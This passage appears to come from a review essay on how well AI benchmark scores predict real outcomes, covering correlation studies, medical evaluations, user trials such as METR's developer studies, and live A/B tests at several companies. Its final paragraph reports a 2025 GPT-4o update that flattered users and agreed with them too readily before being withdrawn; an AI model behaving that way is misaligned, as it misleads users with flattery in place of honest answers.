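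In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used this pattern to predict missing scores. They collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation. Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, their method predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When they tested it on 27 models using only data from before each model's release, the median error was 4.8 points.

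This is the strongest evidence that benchmark scores carry over to other tests. A model that is far ahead on one demanding benchmark will probably be ahead on most others. The method is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. It ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly, but only when Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed a margin of five points, and leading models often differ by less than that.

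Both studies predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and neither compares them with any outcome outside the benchmarks. If developers train their models for all the popular benchmarks at once, the scores could rise together without a matching gain in the models' usefulness.

### Shared progress over time

Newer models tend to score higher on everything, so two benchmarks will correlate across models released over several years even if they have little else in common. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

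A partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that a third variable explains. If x and y are two sets of scores and t is the release date, it is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) ÷ √((1 − r_xt²) × (1 − r_yt²))

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate 0.7 with release date and 0.8 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for release date, is (0.8 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or 0.61, so their scores are still substantially correlated among models of the same age. If the benchmarks correlated only 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.02, and release date would account for nearly all of the correlation between them.

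When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting scores on an older leaderboard for model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial common factor remained in both cases.

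Whether to adjust the correlation for date depends on the decision. A company considering whether to replace a two-year-old model can use the raw correlation, since it would partly be buying two years of progress, but it should use the adjusted one when choosing between models from the same month.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work. One is GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, and the others test agents on command-line work and in simulated conversations with customers. These four did not form a separate factor under a rule set before the analysis.

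Zhu then predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically significant with the linear methods, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the information that a single average misses isn't specific to paid work. The eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so these results can't show how well academic tests alone would have done.

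In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap occupational benchmarks could predict GDPval scores. They asked GPT-5-mini to play a worker in a given job and provide a prompt that had saved the worker time on a task. A stronger model checked that the prompt was realistic and answerable. This produced 50 prompts for each of 43 occupations, and a judge model graded ten models' answers.

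The occupational benchmarks' rankings of ten models correlated 0.67 on average with GDPval's rankings for the same occupations. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because the same ten models appear in all of them. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. They also cost less than $1,000 to write, while Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

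Wan and colleagues also built benchmarks for specific work activities, some from invented prompts and some from real users' requests. Model rankings correlated 0.86 on average between invented-prompt benchmarks for different activities, but only 0.67 between invented-prompt and real-prompt benchmarks for the same activity. The source of the prompts affected the rankings more than the kind of work did. GDPval's tasks come from people who do the jobs, but it is a fixed test without live users, so predicting GDPval scores is only a step towards predicting results at work.

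### Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that require common sense. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on four such benchmarks. In WinoGrande, for example, a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They then ran the same models on eight other tasks involving things like sarcasm, indirect requests and the order of events.

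Benchmark scores clearly predicted results on two of the eight tasks: False Beliefs, which requires a model to work out what a character believes, and TRIP, which requires it to track physical changes in a story. Correlations with the sarcasm task were less consistent. On a task about what a sentence implies without stating it, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse on one of the two metrics.

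The benchmarks poorly predicted which models did best on the tasks. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, measuring overlap as the number of models on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap is 0.2 when the lists share one model and 0.5 when they share two. The average overlap was never above 0.25. A model's benchmark rank differed from its task rank by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 places if the rankings of the 23 models had been unrelated.

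No correlation remained statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family, scores on general benchmarks and the number of tests they ran. The benchmarks may still add information, because some of the adjusted correlations were large and the sample was small. With 23 models in six families, adjusting for family means comparing each model with only about three others.

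They therefore also tried to predict the results of each family from the other five. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average and negative for worse ones. For False Beliefs, R² rose from −0.28 with only model size and general benchmarks to 0.48 when they added the best set of commonsense scores. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. It also rose, to 0.24, for a task on what a sentence takes for granted. For sarcasm and for a task on emotions and intentions called CEI, R² was negative whichever scores they used.

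Overall, benchmark-task pairs with matching subjects, such as a test of social common sense and a social task, correlated less than pairs with different subjects. Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmark labels is consistent with this.

The eight tasks are also offline tests. Gevers and Daelemans scored them by the probability that a model assigned to each answer option, and nobody used the models' output. The models are fairly small (1 to 72 billion parameters) and old, including early families such as OPT and Pythia, so the results may not apply to current leading models.

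Some of the tasks also have very few items, which lowers correlations. CEI has only 31, so a model that is right half the time will typically score about nine points too high or too low by chance. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points, that noise alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.6.

### Whether cleaning a benchmark improves prediction

Gevers and Daelemans also tested a revised version of each commonsense benchmark. The makers of two benchmarks had removed faulty items, and the makers of the other two had reworded the items. If flaws in the original versions had been hiding real differences between models, the revised versions should have predicted performance on the eight tasks better.

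Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had and predicted the tasks about as well. The fourth, WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, ranked the models differently and was much worse at predicting one task, False Beliefs. Its correlation with that task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

Errors that affect all models alike don't change their order, so removing them can't improve a rank correlation much. Rewording an item can remove its flaws, but it can also change what the item tests.

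In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from cleaning a set of medical questions. They ran 71 models on 1,100 exam questions and compared the ranking with ten outside evaluations. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Correct answers to more informative questions count for more. They also tried dropping 455 questions that did not fit well with the others on the same topic.

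Six of the outside evaluations had a statistically meaningful correlation with the exam ranking. The new method's ranking correlated slightly better than plain accuracy with four of these and equally well with the other two. The largest gain was on a safety test with 14 models, where Kendall's tau rose from 0.51 to 0.55, equivalent to putting two more of the 91 pairs of models in the right order. Dropping the 455 questions changed only one of the ten results, by 0.004.

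### Reweighting questions to match preferences

Benchmark makers can also weight questions by how well each one predicts a particular outcome. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, using 4,364 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger, held-out models.

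For models with over 70 billion parameters, the plain average of all the questions correlated with the preference rankings at only 0.04 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 to 0.71 for the reweighted average. Using only the most closely related of 52 tasks achieved much of this improvement, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.54, so a buyer may gain a lot by choosing a relevant test instead of averaging everything.

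Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the preferences with reward models instead of asking people to rank these models. Developers train reward models to imitate judgements of quality, and some of those judgements came from GPT-4. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers could identify the right 20 only in hindsight. They concede that anyone who already has a reliable ranking may not need a new benchmark to reproduce it.

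People may also disagree about which model is best. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and compared each ranking with the one for all users. The average correlation was 0.04 with one standard rating method and 0.43 with another. This large difference suggests that many users cast too few votes for a stable ranking, so their tastes may differ less than the 0.04 correlation implies.

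### Medical exams and clinical tasks

Medicine has more studies of this kind than most fields, because developers often report scores on licensing exam questions. Luo and colleagues' results with plain exam accuracy include these:

| Outside evaluation | Models in common | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences on medical questions | 36 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Experts' preferences on medical questions | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
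| HealthBench, health conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| MedHELM, mixed medical tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Summaries of clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

Exam scores moderately predicted which model people would prefer. Models with higher exam scores were slightly worse at summarising clinical notes, though a correlation of this size among 14 models could be due to chance. These results are not a good reason for a hospital to choose note-summarising software by exam score.

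In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each question in MedQA, a benchmark built from US licensing exams, with ten doctors' notes from real patient records. Each note's assessment and plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis in the right answer. They then tested seven models on the questions and the notes.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records |
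|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.03, so in this sample exam scores did not predict which model would do better on the records. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records, which lowered its score, but excluding GPT-4 still gives a correlation of only 0.13. But with seven models, the 95% interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

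Alaa and colleagues also found that models did slightly better on patients who matched exam questions the models had answered correctly. On average, they were right on 45% of these patients' records, compared with 36% of all records. The match between questions and patients was rough, and MedQA, unlike the records, offers answer options, which probably explains part of the fall in accuracy from the exam to the records.

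*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and reports that leading models scored 84–90% on exam questions but 45–69% on tests of clinical practice. It concludes that exam scores are misleading proxies for readiness. Its figures show that exam scores overstate accuracy on practice tasks, but they don't show that exams rank models badly.

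### Few models and related models

In Luo and colleagues' data, the exam ranking matched one set of expert preferences perfectly (tau = 1), but only three models appeared in both, and rankings of three models match by chance one time in six. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) compares six models' accuracy on a test of real clinical cases with evaluators' perceptions of their capability, and reports an R² of 0.97. That R² comes from a smooth curve fitted to six points, and a flexible curve can fit six points closely and still predict a seventh badly.

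When a study tests many benchmarks on a few models, some benchmarks will almost certainly match the outcome by chance. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 categories of human preference, using over 2,000 annotators' judgments of more than 13,000 conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. But the study included only four models, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Even if every ranking were random, about 370 of the 8,800 pairs of benchmark and category would match perfectly.

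The four were also the same model, Llama 2 Chat, in four sizes. Larger versions are usually better at most things, so almost any two abilities that improve with size will correlate, even if neither depends on the other. The exceptions are therefore more informative. Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest answers mostly fell as benchmark scores rose, and the highest-scoring version was not the safest.

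Gevers and Daelemans left out a whole model family, which is a better test than leaving out one model at a time because other models in the same family can't help to predict the one left out. Counting several settings of the same model as separate data points causes a similar problem. Zhu checked for this by keeping one configuration per model, which left 89, and three factors still had a small advantage over a single average.

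### Narrow ranges among leading models

Studies that include both very weak and very strong models tend to find high correlations, but a buyer usually compares only a few strong ones. Suppose a benchmark and an outcome correlate 0.9 across all models, and the standard deviation of scores on a buyer's shortlist is a third of that for the whole group. If outcomes are equally scattered around the trend in both groups, the correlation within the shortlist is only about 0.57. The benchmark would rank about 86% of pairs of models correctly across the whole group, but only about 69% within the shortlist.

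Choosing the wrong model from the shortlist usually matters less, because the shortlisted models also differ less in the outcome. In this example, their outcomes vary about half as much as the whole group's.

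## Randomised trials with recruited users

A randomised trial measures what people achieve when they use a model, whereas most correlation studies compare a benchmark with some other judgement of the model's output. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign each person or task to one of several conditions, called arms, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the system.

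A trial that gives some users a model and others no AI shows whether the model helps. Buyers who choose by benchmark score need to know whether a higher-scoring model helps more, which requires a trial that compares two models. Few trials do this. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve earlier studies of programmers working with language models, each of which tested only one model.

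### Medical advice for the public

In an Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Some used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them alone. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

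The models' own accuracy was 60 points off as a forecast of the trial's results. Errors in an answer key rarely explain a gap that large, and the models clearly had the medical knowledge. When tested alone, they received the full written scenario, but in the trial they had only what a participant chose to type.

Participants left out important symptoms, and they often failed to choose the right condition as their answer even when a model had mentioned it. Bean's team also ran the test with a language model playing the participants, but the results did not predict how badly real people would do. Simulated patients tend to report their symptoms more completely than people do.

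The trial used models from 2024, and its participants were acting out an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too unwell to read a long reply.

### Incomplete questions

Whoever writes an exam question decides which facts matter and includes them, but patients often don't know which facts a doctor needs. Hua and colleagues cite an older study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and their own questions alone.

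In July 2026 they tested how three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, handle a vague first message. They wrote four scripts in which a patient reveals the danger gradually. In one, the patient first reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The patient later mentions insulin, a skipped dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

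None of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medication. Across all four scripts, 9 of the 12 first replies included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues added a general instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies included home-care advice, but only one of the three to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medication.

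The models did much better once the patient had supplied the facts. Without the added instruction, they corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping off the symptoms, in 8 of 9 relevant conversations. They also asked questions immediately when the patient's opening complaint was chest pain. They did worst when the first message sounded harmless.

This demonstration used four scripts, each run once per model and condition, so it can't show how often real patients get poor advice. It does show that current models can still miss a fact that an exam question would have stated. Home-care advice in a first reply isn't always unsafe, but a patient who stops reading there may never mention the insulin.

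### Misplaced trust

Users have to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both, comparing 46 physicians' answers to clinical cases with and without a model's help (736 pairs of answers). Accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%) with the model's help. Some of this gain may have come from physicians considering the same case twice.

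Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and rejected its answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

These rates help to explain why a better model improves its users' results by less than its score suggests. If the model's errors are unrelated to the user's:

accuracy with advice = h × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − q)] + (1 − h) × m × p

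Here h is the user's accuracy alone, m is the model's accuracy, p is how often a user who is wrong adopts right advice, and q is how often a user who is right resists wrong advice. If h is 70%, p is 64% and q is 65%, advice from a model that is right 90% of the time raises the user's accuracy to 85%. Raising the model's accuracy by five points, to 95%, raises the user's by only about two more, to 87%.

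Trust also depends on presentation. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's advice, they adopted right answers more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong ones far less often (35% against 92%). For the same 70% user, the formula gives these results:

| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 79% | 74% |
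| With a supporting citation | 86% | 66% |

The extra trust makes the user more accurate with the good model, but less accurate than working alone with the poor one. It can also reverse a ranking. This user would reach 83% with a model that is right 85% of the time and gives supporting citations, which is higher than they would reach with a 90% model that gives none.

The citations themselves may have had a smaller effect than this. The physicians judged which citations supported the advice, and those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

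### Programmers with better and worse models

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether models with higher scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, make people code faster. Their 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. A control group had no model. The others used models from the CodeLlama and GPT families, through either autocomplete, which suggests code as the user types, or a chat window. The models received only what the participants typed, not the task description.

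The control group averaged 400 seconds per task. Participants with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster (p = 0.04), and those with CodeLlama-34b were 64 seconds faster, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, were 10 seconds slower. No model led to a statistically significant increase in the number of tasks completed.

The benchmark therefore got the broad order right, but the size of its gaps was a poor guide. For the chat versions:

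| Comparison | Relative gain on HumanEval | Reduction in time per task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond a certain point. The intervals are too wide to establish this, because the true benefit of the second upgrade could be as large as that of the first. They also found no significant difference in speed between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o came out after the main study, so they added its group later and did not assign people to it at random.

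The kind of task mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Participants with a model spent 26.3% less time rearranging data and 17.1% less editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the models helped least on the kind of problem that benchmark tests.

Users' preferences predicted their speed less well than the benchmark did. Participants finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the weaker CodeLlama-7b, but they rated it less helpful and accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b. Some complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or that its chat replies were slow.

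The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. Participants could not use a search engine, which put the control group at a disadvantage. The tasks were short, which left little time for the benefits of a model's help to accumulate.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had far fewer programmers, but they did real work. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

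Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks in the AI arm happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

The developers had expected the opposite, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A company that measured the benefit of AI by asking its programmers could conclude that it saved time when it had slowed them down.

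Benchmark-style results gave some reason for optimism. In METR's first patch review, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed all the tests in 38% of its runs on similar work. But a pass rate can't be converted into time saved without knowing how long people spend on the agent's work. Suppose a developer tries an agent first, spends t minutes prompting, waiting and checking, and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. If the task takes T minutes by hand and a share s of the agent's attempts are usable, the expected time is:

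t + (1 − s) × T

The agent saves time only if the time spent checking its work, t, is less than s × T, where s is the share of its work that is usable and T is the time the task takes without the agent. For a two-hour task and a usable share of 38%, checking must take less than about 46 minutes. If the developer finds only 20% usable, because passing the tests isn't enough, the limit falls to 24 minutes. A benchmark can at best estimate s, because checking time depends on the developer and the project.

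Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting.

These developers also had unusually little to gain from AI because they already knew their projects well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues think AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

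The result is also statistically fragile. The interval nearly reaches zero and reflects only chance variation within this trial, so a repeat with other developers and projects could differ by more than the interval suggests. The forum post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much results usually vary between studies, using collections of randomised trials on other subjects, and applies those estimates to METR's trial.

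### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

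A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers don't submit the tasks on which it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but the trial will find a saving of 10% if the developer submits only the first six.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for the new developers is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what developers said in interviews. It also believes that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates.

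Time had also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was no longer clear what the hours they reported for a task meant. Others did different kinds of work when they had AI, or said the quality of the finished work differed, for instance in how much testing or documentation it included.

One solution is to give every participant AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

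This is the comparison a buyer of a new model would want, and no participant had to give up AI. But it comes from a single task, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for a programmer whose day includes meetings, reviews and unclear requests. The task's result can also be measured by software, and METR has found models strongest on that kind of work. The pilot had no arm without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped compared with working alone.

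A speed-up of 1.8 times also doesn't mean the final result was 1.8 times as good. A slow script often gets harder to improve as the work goes on. If progress had nearly stopped by the fifth hour, the two groups could have finished the day with almost equally fast scripts.

### Tutors and smoking letters

Some outcomes depend even more on what users do. Suppose three schools buy the same AI maths tutor. Exam results might rise at the school where teachers build lessons around it, stay the same where pupils ignore it, and fall where pupils let it do their homework. The model's score on a test of how well it solves or explains maths problems would be the same in all three cases.

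STOP, a system from around 2000, generated letters that encouraged smokers to quit and adapted each letter to its reader. A trial with 2,553 smokers found no benefit from the adapted letters, but few smokers quit in any given period, so even a trial of this size could miss a small effect. Comparing the letters with ones written by human experts could have shown whether STOP wrote well, but even a well-written letter may not persuade a smoker to quit.

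### What a more precise trial would cost

Trials are too imprecise to separate models that are nearly equal. METR's 2025 trial used 246 tasks, and its interval extended about 18 points either side of the estimate. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing it to five points would take roughly 14 times as many tasks, or about 3,400. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be about $1 million.

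Trials are also slow. METR collected the data for its first trial between February and June 2025, and by the following February it thought the result was probably out of date. Testing a new model requires new participants or at least new tasks, because people who have already solved a problem will be faster the second time.

A cheaper design drops the control group. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long each task would take a person without AI, then timing people who do it with the latest model. It estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Because nobody would have to work without AI, this design would also solve METR's recruitment problem.

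The estimates are the weak point. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI correlated with the actual times at 0.59, so they were a useful guide to which tasks were long. A consistent bias would matter more. If all the estimates were 20% too high, a model that saved no time would appear to save 17%. Comparing two models against the same estimates would largely cancel this bias, but would show only which model was faster, not whether either was worth using.

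## Live tests and records of deployed systems

Companies can measure outcomes among a system's existing users, but they publish few of the results. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, for papers with figures on how a deployed system had affected something its owner or users cared about, and found 45 among 105,850.

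The search matched words such as "deployed" and "A/B test" in titles and abstracts. It would have missed four of ten relevant papers that Reiter had already found by reading abstracts, so Reiter estimates that the true share is about 0.1%, and probably between 0.05% and 0.2%.

Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the live result at least half a page and a table or figure. In one 2024 paper on matching addresses, the researchers described their offline test in detail but gave only a few sentences to a live test in which delivery defects fell by 8.79%. The survey leaves out medical journals, which publish fuller studies, and unpublished company tests.

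### How an A/B test checks an offline score

Of the 45 papers, 37 used A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current version of a system or a new one. A single test shows whether one change helped. To learn whether offline scores predict live results, a company needs to compare the offline and live gains from many changes. If the scores predict well, the changes with the largest offline gains should also have the largest live gains.

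### Booking.com's models

Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of the travel site Booking.com made this comparison in *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). Their models did tasks such as ranking places to stay or predicting whether a visitor was planning a family trip. Each data point compared a model that had already succeeded in a live test with a newer one.

Data Science Central reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline gains and business gains. The data covered 46 models in 23 pairs, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. A strong positive link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

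Noise in live test results also lowers the measured correlation between offline scores and live gains. If the true gains have a standard deviation of one percentage point and each live test has a standard error of one point, even a perfect offline forecast of the true gains would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured gains.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons why a better model may not bring in more business. There may be no more value to gain, or the model may have become better at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle people. A more accurate model could even lose money if it takes longer to run. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its responses by about 30%, the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) fell by about 0.5%.

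Another reason is that the old and new models often give the same output. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019), slides on the paper, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. Its replacement corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, yet the two models differ in only 15% of cases.

The other 85% of users get the same result from either model, so including them adds noise but no information. Booking.com therefore compares only the users for whom the models disagree. In Motohashi's example, this would cut the number of visitors needed for the test to about a seventh, provided those users' purchases vary about as much as everyone else's.

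### Translated listings on Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, used a generic translation engine that translated "clutch" as the car part, although on Etsy the word nearly always means a purse. Russell and Gillespie (2016), in *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing*, describe three customised English–French systems they trained on Etsy's listings. They first compared each system with the generic engine using BLEU, then asked bilingual crowd workers which translation they preferred, without telling them which system had produced each one.

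| System | BLEU gain over the generic engine | Workers preferred the custom system | Workers preferred the generic engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 34% | 29% |
| 2 | 12.0 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 36% | 27% |

System 2 had the largest gain in BLEU, but workers chose its translations less often than the generic engine's. Only System 3, which Russell and Gillespie had tuned with 2,000 professional translations, had a lead too large to be chance. The BLEU test sentences came from sellers' own translations. Some of these may have been poor, so a system could score well by imitating poor translations.

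Etsy then tested System 3 live for 66 days with 88,106 visitors. The conversion rate was 8.7% higher with System 3 than with the generic engine (95% interval 2.6% to 14.8%). This is a relative increase, so if 2% of visits ended in a purchase with the generic engine, about 2.2% would with System 3.

The test shows that better translation can increase sales, but it does not show whether BLEU can identify the better translation system. A team that relied on BLEU would have launched System 2. Etsy did not test System 2 live, so its effect on sales is unknown.

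### Product search at Amazon

Offline scores predicted live results much better at Amazon. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. For the offline test, they replayed about two million queries shortly after customers made them. A ranking scored well if the products customers had bought appeared near the top.

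The live test used interleaving, which merges both models' results into one list and tracks which model's products customers buy. Each customer in effect compares the two models directly, so interleaving needs far less traffic than an A/B test, which splits customers into two groups. It shows which model is better, but it is less reliable for estimating how much a shop's total sales would change.

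The best offline metrics agreed with the live test on the winner for 94% of all pairs, and for 97% of the 101 pairs whose live difference was statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues scored rankings by each product's estimated probability of purchase instead of by actual purchases, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Amazon's offline test was unusually close to live use. Its queries were recent and came from the same customers, and both its answer key and the live outcome were based on purchases. An offline score for guessing whether someone is planning a family trip is much less directly related to whether that person makes a booking.

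The two companies also measured agreement differently. Wang and colleagues counted only how often the offline test predicted the winner correctly, which is easier than predicting the size of a gain. In most of their pairs, the models differed enough for the live test to distinguish them clearly, while a company refining a mature product may be comparing models that are almost equally good.

### Language-model products

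GitHub made a similar comparison for Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares scores on five offline benchmarks with the results of full A/B tests for 20 candidate models. Some scores were associated with a closely related live measure. For example, one benchmark's ratings of undesirable suggestions corresponded to changes in how many suggestions programmers dismissed. But another association changed direction between the two phases of the project.

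The paper concludes that the results are not "a validated offline ranking of online performance". Some of the associations may be due to chance, although the researchers adjusted for the number of pairs they tested. A benchmark may be a useful warning about one kind of fault even if it can't pick the best model overall.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines when an offline gain is good enough evidence to launch a change without an A/B test. It borrows a distinction from clinical trials, where a test result can track patients' health without predicting whether a drug will help them. Similarly, chatbot customers with simple questions may get high-scoring replies and leave satisfied, so scores and satisfaction correlate across conversations. A new prompt could still raise the scores without satisfying more customers.

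The paper therefore recommends learning from past changes of the same kind, such as earlier prompt revisions. Suppose the insurer has A/B tested many new prompts for its chatbot. Each extra point on its offline test has typically come with a 0.4-point increase in the share of questions resolved. Results have varied around that forecast with a standard deviation of one point.

A new prompt that gains six points offline would then be expected to raise the share of questions resolved by 2.4 points, give or take about two, so the insurer could launch it. A prompt that gains two points would be expected to raise it by 0.8, give or take two, so it would need an A/B test. The rule would not apply if the insurer replaced the underlying model, because the relationship might then be different.

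### Failures that tests missed

A live test can mislead when it measures only people's immediate reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in offline tests and A/B tests. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

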